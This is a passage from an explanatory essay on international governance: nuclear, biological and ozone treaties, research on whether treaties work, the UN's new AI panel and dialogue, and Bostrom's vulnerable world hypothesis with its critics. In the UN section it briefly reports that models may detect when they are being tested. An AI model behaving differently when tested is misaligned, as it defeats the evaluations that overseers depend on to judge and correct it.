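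The plan also had a technical weakness. Its designers hoped that an additive would make reactor fuel useless for weapons, but nobody has found a reliable one. Baruch put much of his effort into abolishing the veto, which critics such as Wallace considered irrelevant. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war, and abolishing the veto would not have made that war easier to fight.

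Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons treat the plan as a warning, though some have recently revived the idea of an international body that would control the dangerous work itself. The episode gives them some encouragement because, for a few months, the only country with the bomb had an official policy of handing it over, which would have seemed absurd a year earlier. But the world's nuclear arsenal then grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

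### A treaty with inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them for the time being if they joined, but required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

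The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to acquire them. These states must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to notice in time if a government diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Such checks are feasible partly because, as *Silicon Sovereigns* points out, nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that only some places have.

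Counting declared nuclear material does not reveal undeclared sites. Iraq was a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in good standing when inspectors discovered its large secret nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors much wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026, nine did. American protection, the cost of a bomb and changes of government all led countries to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also helped in cases that resembled an assurance game, where each country would forgo the bomb if it knew its neighbours would too. Inspectors could show each country that its neighbours were not building one. South Africa dismantled the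 six bombs it had built, joined the treaty in 1991 and let inspectors confirm that the bombs were gone.

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA samples showed that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspicious sites and announced in 1993 that it was leaving. The treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but the Security Council took no action when the IAEA reported the case in 2003 and imposed sanctions only after the test.

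Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it, and they decide by consensus. The meeting that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks on a final document. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because he saw no consensus. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

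Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that these meetings should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might produce a document, but the members disagree about more than the Middle East. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

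The treaty stays in force when a conference fails, so inspections and promises continue. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. The IAEA's board had found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement, but other governments may still conclude that accepting inspectors offers little protection, especially as North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not suffered a similar attack.

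### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapon, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Countries agreed to it fairly easily because President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, and most generals considered germs unreliable. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

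The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then began its largest biological weapons programme soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Other governments strongly suspected otherwise but had no right to inspect. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

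Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections they could not check, so the treaty did little to build the trust that an assurance game requires.

Checking for biological weapons is much harder than counting plutonium. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small amount can be enough because living things multiply. From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system under which countries would declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would put commercial and military secrets at risk. As with the Baruch Plan, visits thorough enough to reassure other countries would also have revealed things the host wanted to hide.

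The convention may still have discouraged some governments, since no country today openly defends having such weapons. It could also become a basis for stricter rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* considers how to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check who is ordering what. This is a weakest-link problem, because a buyer could turn to any country that doesn't require checks. The paper argues that states would not need a new treaty, because they could clarify that the convention already requires such screening, as does Resolution 1540, a 2004 Security Council decision that obliges all countries to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. But it suggests that states would find it hard to agree even on this at present.

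### Why the ozone treaty did better

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Its members could tighten the limits for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that included majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limits would apply to every member, even those that had voted against them. In practice, members have reached these decisions by consensus, but a country that might lose a vote has less power to hold out. Within five years, the members had replaced the 50 per cent cut with an almost complete phase-out by 1996 for developed countries.

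The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members soon stopped buying CFCs from non-members. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to them and buying their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost customers and suppliers, and lost more of them as membership grew. These trade bans worked like the tariff in a climate club but cost members much less, because only a few countries made CFCs and substitutes were on the way. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

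The threat of lost trade might not have persuaded poorer countries by itself. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The committee that runs the fund has equal numbers of seats for developed and developing countries, and has approved more than $4 billion in spending. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

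Governments report their own production and trade of CFCs, but others can check those reports. The gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can measure the total from a mountaintop in Hawaii. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make foam. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back to their earlier level. Scientists could detect the emissions without China's permission, but stopping them required its cooperation.

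The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and other bodies found that ozone in the upper stratosphere was increasing by roughly 1 to 2 per cent a decade. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow even under a treaty that almost everyone obeys, because ozone-depleting gases stay in the air for decades.

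### What do treaties change?

Four cases are too few to show how well treaties usually work. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) notes that there are more than 250,000 treaties, but nobody had brought together the research on their effects until that year, when the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and his colleagues did so in the journal *PNAS*. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman explains that the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had quantified a treaty's effects. For the main calculation, they combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

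The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers generally found no such effects in the other areas, and some treaties may have done harm. For instance, a repressive government can win approval by signing a human rights treaty and then continue its repression, because hardly anyone checks.

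Hoffman's team also compared four features of treaties: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial penalties and expulsion from a treaty's institutions as examples of such mechanisms. The team had listed this comparison in advance in its published plan for the review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*.

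These findings fit the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol well. But the Montreal Protocol succeeded in a field, the environment, where the average result was poor, so a poor average doesn't rule out individual successes. Treaties meant to prevent rare disasters are also hard to judge statistically. If a treaty reduced the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to half a per cent, decades of peace would look much the same with or without it.

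A more general difficulty is that countries choose which treaties to sign. If 60 of 100 countries already intend to stop testing a weapon, and only those 60 sign a ban, every member will comply and some outsiders will not, even though the ban has changed nothing. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) tested for this effect in a rule of the International Monetary Fund under which countries promise not to restrict foreign payments for things like imports. Countries that had accepted the rule had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly records, against 76 per cent for countries that had not. But most of the change came before countries accepted the rule. The share of future members with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before they joined.

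An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons allowed for measurable differences between countries and found that the rule still had a substantial effect. von Stein also allowed for hidden differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that the rule both attracted countries that were ready to comply and then held them to it, according to *New View on Treaty Effects*. The researchers disagree about how to estimate the hidden differences, which nobody can observe directly.

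Selection can also make a useful treaty look bad. Suppose the countries with the worst epidemics sign a health treaty that halves their deaths from 20 to 10 per 100,000 people, while the countries that stay out have always had 5. Members will still have twice the death rate of outsiders. Governments are also more willing to accept strict rules on problems they can solve easily, so the hardest problems tend to get weak treaties with poor results. The finding on enforcement may partly reflect selection too, because states are more willing to accept penalties they never expect to face. The evidence is good reason to doubt a treaty without enforcement, but adding penalties to a weak treaty might not make it work, and a reluctant government might then refuse to sign.

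### The price of asking everyone

Worldwide agreements can have the widest reach of any arrangement short of a world government, but they depend on consent. A country that refuses to join has no duties under the treaty, and important countries often refuse. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States enters into more than two hundred treaties a year but has failed to ratify several that most of the world supports. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can prevent it, and the 34 from the least populous states represent less than a tenth of the American population. The Security Council can bind countries without their consent, as it did with Resolution 1540, but any of its five permanent members can veto action against itself or its friends.

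A consensus rule gives every participating state a veto. As in the earlier example of twenty states ratifying a treaty, small chances of refusal add up. If each of the 130 states at the 2026 review conference had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be 73 per cent. In reality, objections cluster around disputes such as the one over Iran.

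Negotiators can avoid vetoes by writing a text that offends nobody, but this produces a *weak common denominator*. If five countries would accept inspections up to a strictness of 9, 8, 8, 6 and 2, an agreement among all five can be no stricter than 2. The first four could agree on 6, which would be better unless the fifth country were the one they were worried about, in which case the agreement would be useless. The Montreal Protocol offered a third option, starting with a weak agreement and strengthening it by majority vote, but only governments that trusted the process would accept that.

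Treaties are also slow to take effect after governments have agreed on the text. The ozone treaty took about sixteen months and the Biological Weapons Convention almost three years. Such delays hardly matter for a technology that changes slowly, but AI training is becoming more efficient so quickly that a limit on computation could be far too loose by the time it took effect, unless members could revise it easily.

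Finally, a country can leave either the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Governments probably would not have joined without this right, but it lets a country enjoy the benefits of membership while it learns the techniques it needs to build weapons, and then leave, as North Korea did. A stricter rule could require a departing member to return the equipment and materials it had received, though someone would still have to enforce it.

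### The United Nations and AI

The newest worldwide bodies avoid most of these problems because they don't try to control anything. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members come from all the UN's regions and don't represent their governments or employers, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027.

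The report found that AI was improving faster than people could measure or govern it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-leads the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable systems. The panel also warned that clear evidence about AI may come too late, which is in effect the Collingridge dilemma.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out what scientists agree and disagree about, but doesn't recommend policies. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) explains that military AI and autonomous weapons are outside the panel's remit. The panel may write shorter reports on particular topics, but it can't inspect a laboratory or force a company to hand over data. Its inability to demand data is a serious limit because the obstacles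 it reported include companies knowing more than outsiders about their own systems, and models that may detect when someone is testing them. Scientists could find illegal CFCs by sampling the air, but they can't learn about an unreleased model that way.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can speak there, but the meeting cannot make binding rules. IISD (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. A "red line" is a use or ability that everyone agrees to rule out, and setting one would take a separate agreement between governments. Guterres seems to accept this division of labour. When he presented the panel's report, he said what to do with the science was now "up to all of us",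 according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

Both bodies may be most useful to countries that other talks leave out. By the UN's count, 118 countries had taken no part in any of the major international efforts to govern AI. Most of them can't test advanced models themselves, and the panel gives them an assessment that doesn't come from the US government, the Chinese government or a company with a commercial interest. But having a voice in these bodies doesn't guarantee them influence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing power and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. The companies that build the most powerful models are also not members of the UN, and *Silicon Sovereigns* describes international organisations as often badly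 suited to including private companies, and sometimes strongly opposed to it.

The United States has openly opposed worldwide rules on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, endorsed a statement that the United States did not sign. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that the American and British governments found the text unclear in practice and too weak on national security. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. President Trump maintained this opposition to global rules at the Shenzhen summit in November.

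Beijing speaks much more warmly of the UN, and the panel includes two Chinese scientists, but China is also building its own institution. On 16 July, ten days after the Geneva meeting began, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in China. The United States was not among them. Xi Jinping gave the main speech at a conference that opened in Shanghai the next day. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the conference as a crucial chance for Beijing to promote its alternative model for developing AI. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an article sympathetic to Trump, presents a statement favouring innovation by ministers from the G20 group of major economies as the beginnings of an American answer. China's ministers had also agreed to that statement.

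Beijing gives up little by supporting the UN's work, since neither of the two UN bodies can restrict a Chinese developer or discuss the Chinese army's use of AI. For the same reason, American opposition protects few American secrets, though it may stop the two bodies from becoming stronger. A better test of either government's attitude would be whether it allowed the panel's scientists to examine its companies' unreleased models.

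## Does dangerous technology make world-level control necessary?

No treaty so far has given the world a reliable way to overrule a powerful state. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that a future technology could make this weakness fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

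### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough to make one.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard could hardly keep the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why. The government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, though people would hide some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, survivors abandon the cities and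 live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police execute people on the spot for having banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

The scenario is less far-fetched than it sounds. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Nuclear bombs are hard to build mainly because the right material is scarce, and nobody knew in 1933 that this would be the main obstacle.

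### The hypothesis

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity.

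The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- Limited global governance: there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Widely differing motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

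He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

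In type 2a, powerful actors have an incentive to cause the destruction. From the mid-1960s both superpowers could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, so each might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.

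In Type 2b, many people each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that the world would warm by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory could cause that, but nearly everyone would have a reason to keep burning fuel.

Type 0 is an accident that better coordination would not have prevented, because everyone involved thought the technology was worth using. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that turned the planet into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Calculations suggest that the chance is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

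| Type | Example | What would prevent devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Very effective policing in every state, and global governance if some states refuse to provide it |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | Strange matter | More caution and better risk assessment |

Bostrom uses "global governance" to mean something stronger than the treaties and UN bodies described earlier. It would have to make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons to refuse. A world government, a dominant superpower or an exceptionally robust system of cooperation between states could do this.

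The policing would also have to be nearly perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that the apocalyptic residual includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If 8,000 people each tried to release a deadly germ and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent, the police could miss at most about one attempt in 800,000. A country of 80 million people that refused to police this way would leave about 80 potential attackers free, so every other country would have a reason to force it to comply.

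To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

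### The argument in steps

The case for world-level control can be set out like this:

1. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain a capability that makes devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.
2. Technological development will continue, because halting it everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, greater caution and attempts to change people's motives would each fail against some of these capabilities.
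4. So the world can gain a general ability to protect itself only through very effective policing and strong global governance.
5. That protection is worth its costs and dangers.
6. So the world should build it, and should start before the danger is visible, because it would take years.

Bostrom argues for the second, third and fourth steps. He leaves the first open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether the protection would be worth having overall. He says his paper gives only one reason in its favour, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to how likely the hypothesis is.

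Maxwell Tabarrok, in the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, reads Bostrom as saying that even a slight belief in the vulnerable world hypothesis calls for constant surveillance of everyone. But a reader's comment on the essay points out that Bostrom calls a state's refusal of such surveillance unacceptable only if one malicious act could kill billions.

A vulnerable world needs much stronger control almost by definition, because Bostrom calls a world vulnerable only if it faces devastation unless it leaves the semi-anarchic condition. The exception is that the world could in principle leave that condition by changing people's motives instead of controlling what they do. Bostrom argues that this would rarely be enough for type 1. Suppose nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or a million, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Halving the number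 of willing attackers helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are six such ranges between one and a million, so it lowers the risk by only about 5 percentage points. Changing motives works better for type 2a, where it might be enough for two governments to become less hostile.

### Is destruction getting easier?

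The economist Robin Hanson responded in 2018, when the paper first circulated, with a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more harm with germs, bombs and computers, but Hanson had not seen a data series showing this for any kind of harm. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person working alone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become much more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The heaviest weapons also need large support teams.

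Kelly's claim may be too strong, since in 2015 a single airline pilot killed 149 other people by crashing his plane. But Hanson is right to ask for data from anyone who says that the danger is already growing. His objection is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because one sudden discovery could make it true. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosive power up to 1944. Nielsen mentions Admiral William Leahy, who said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

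Nielsen calls the opposite view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He once took this for granted but now has doubts. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent. Neither another century of survival nor a catastrophe would settle which is right, since a catastrophe could happen without having been nearly inevitable.

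Nielsen disputes the reassuring argument that any simple recipe for disaster would already have occurred by chance in Earth's long history. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while people who understand matter can search for the dangerous ones on purpose. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, yet anyone who learned enough chemistry could set the ground alight. He has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, and the example does not show how likely such recipes are on Earth.

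### Could people avoid the black balls?

Inventors usually have some idea of what they are looking for, unlike someone drawing from an urn. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then tries to control its results through policing. Ćirković would rather intervene earlier. Researchers would map how possible technologies depend on one another, as in the "tech trees" of strategy games, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He compares this to the work of a car mechanic, who needs to know what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail, but not every part in detail.

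Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give a clue to their colour, and advises against work on lasers for enriching uranium, because a cheaper method would make bombs easier to build. But such a map would have to show technologies that depend on ideas nobody has had yet, which, if Popper is right, nobody can fully predict. The map would also be most useful to the people it was meant to thwart. Ćirković notes that Szilard was inspired by a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war, and Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of the leading AI companies. Even a secret map would protect the world only if every capable group followed it, so someone would still have to enforce it.

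Cremer and Kemp dispute the idea that technological development has to continue, and accuse Bostrom and like-minded writers of technological determinism. They say Bostrom leaves humanity with a choice between developing dangerous technologies under constant surveillance and halting development, which he also counts as a catastrophe. They see no reason why people couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, without developing everything else.

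The charge of determinism is only partly fair. The hypothesis applies only if development continues, and Bostrom supports stopping particular lines of research. But Cremer and Kemp are right that he relies on a value judgement. He counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Someone content with roughly today's technology could accept the hypothesis and favour stopping most dangerous research over putting everyone under surveillance.

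Action would still have to be worldwide, since a ban fails if one capable country ignores it. Funders and a small community of scientists may be able to hold back a technology few people want, such as mirror life. Governments would probably need inspectors and penalties to hold back one that is profitable or useful in war. Research needs laboratories and funding, so these inspectors would have far fewer people to watch than the officers of the High-tech Panopticon.

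### Could defences arrive in time?

Tabarrok argues that faster progress might be safer. A deadly germ is much less dangerous to people who have cheap vaccines, good protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should draw many balls at once, so that the danger and its antidote are more likely to come out together, and draw quickly, to shorten the time between the two.

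Drawing many balls at once has a fairly small benefit. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two come out together one time in eleven, and the chance that the black ball comes first falls only to about 45 per cent. To reduce that chance to about 25 per cent, they would have to draw half the urn at once.

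Developing antidotes faster could help more. If an antidote takes 20 years to arrive and the chance of disaster is 3 per cent a year until then, the total risk is 46 per cent. Halving the delay reduces it to 26 per cent. But faster research also brings the next danger sooner, and vaccinating billions of people would still be slow.

Tabarrok also points out that rules against dangerous technologies can delay the antidotes. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop law-abiding power companies but not North Korea. This is a good argument against clumsy bans, but the case for developing technology quickly depends on every danger having an antidote. Tabarrok infers this by assuming that a fully developed civilisation would be safe. Bostrom doubts it, and thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons.

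Current evidence on the balance between attack and defence is mixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's finding that in computer security, further investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. That is encouraging for organisations with large security budgets, but the paper notes that an attacker has the advantage over anyone who doesn't invest. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI developed for defence can make attacks easier.

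Even a purely defensive technology could create a type 2a vulnerability. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a leading military power that expected its rivals to develop strong defences might feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage.

### Would the remedy work?

Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new drawbacks. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and suspects that it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that governance would prevent against unlikely ones it would cause. He adds that governments tend to handle extreme scenarios especially badly. Hanson doesn't reject governance altogether, and would give priority to making it work better.

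Surveillance may also be less effective than Bostrom's argument requires. Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The High-tech Panopticon would watch people far more closely, so past programmes are weak evidence of what it could do. But a system that must catch all but one in 800,000 attackers should be supported by stronger evidence. Cremer and Kemp also note that the main creators of catastrophic dangers are armed forces, powerful states and giant technology firms, which often control the surveillance.

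Bostrom concedes part of this. He thinks domestic surveillance does little to stop governments from attacking one another and could even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. So on his account, building the policing without the global governance could be dangerous.

Ćirković adds that oppression may create some of the people whom the police are supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If surveillance grew into totalitarian rule, it could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify more surveillance. Ćirković cites the novel and some scholarship on totalitarianism, but no data on how many people want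 to commit mass murder. Still, if surveillance made just one more person in a million want to destroy civilisation, it would double the residual that Bostrom finds plausible.

Surveillance also wouldn't help against dangers that nobody intends, because there would be no suspicious behaviour to detect. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses the possibility that a certain kind of complexity makes society so fragile that a combination of ordinary failures could become catastrophic.

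Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's solution and suspects there are other solutions. Still, he asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic plans and leave people at least as free as they are now. Most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. Neither has shown that such safeguards would survive a government determined to remove them.

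### A world authority or a few narrow controls?

Bostrom asks only for the ability to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns and to solve coordination problems when failure would devastate civilisation. Even if every step of the argument is sound, it doesn't require a world government with general powers, and states could keep control of schools, taxes and most trade.

Many vulnerabilities can be managed without world-level control. In a type 2b case such as extreme warming, damage builds up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats. A type 2a case involves only a few states, which could agree to dismantle a particular weapon and allow inspections. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to reach such an agreement, but the authority it proposed would have covered only nuclear energy.

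For type 1, much depends on how hard the ingredients are to get. According to Nielsen, the leading American bomb designer Ted Taylor believed that someone who already had the plutonium could make a crude nuclear bomb very simply. Knowledge is therefore not the main barrier, and governments have so far kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by guarding a few materials. For biology, Bostrom similarly suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines, and that staff in some laboratories could be required to pass background checks. This is a weakest-link problem, so the controls would have to apply in every country.

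Bostrom supports such measures as a first step but warns that each covers only some of the possible dangers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly argues that defence policy that deals with threats one at a time can give a false impression of safety when technology is disrupting the whole security order. Narrow controls would fail against a weapon anyone could make from everyday materials. If no defence existed, only something like the High-tech Panopticon might stop it. Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, so he considers the option of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

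The case for universal surveillance depends on how likely this particular kind of weapon is, not on how likely the world is to be vulnerable in some way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a black ball appears this century, a 20 per cent chance that narrow controls and defences would fail against it, and a 50 per cent chance that universal surveillance would then succeed. Building the system would have a 2 per cent chance of preventing devastation. Even a 2 per cent chance of saving more than a billion lives would justify enormous expense, but it would not justify the system if there were a greater chance that those who controlled it would cause an equally bad disaster.

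## What would a single world-level decision-maker be like, and how dangerous?

The people who ran a worldwide security system could do great harm with it, and how likely they would be to do so depends on what kind of authority they belonged to. Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which covers all these kinds of authority. According to *What is a Singleton?* (2005), such an agency has the power to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to control the main features of its territory, including taxation and the division of land. The United Nations has neither power, since it depends on its members for money and troops.

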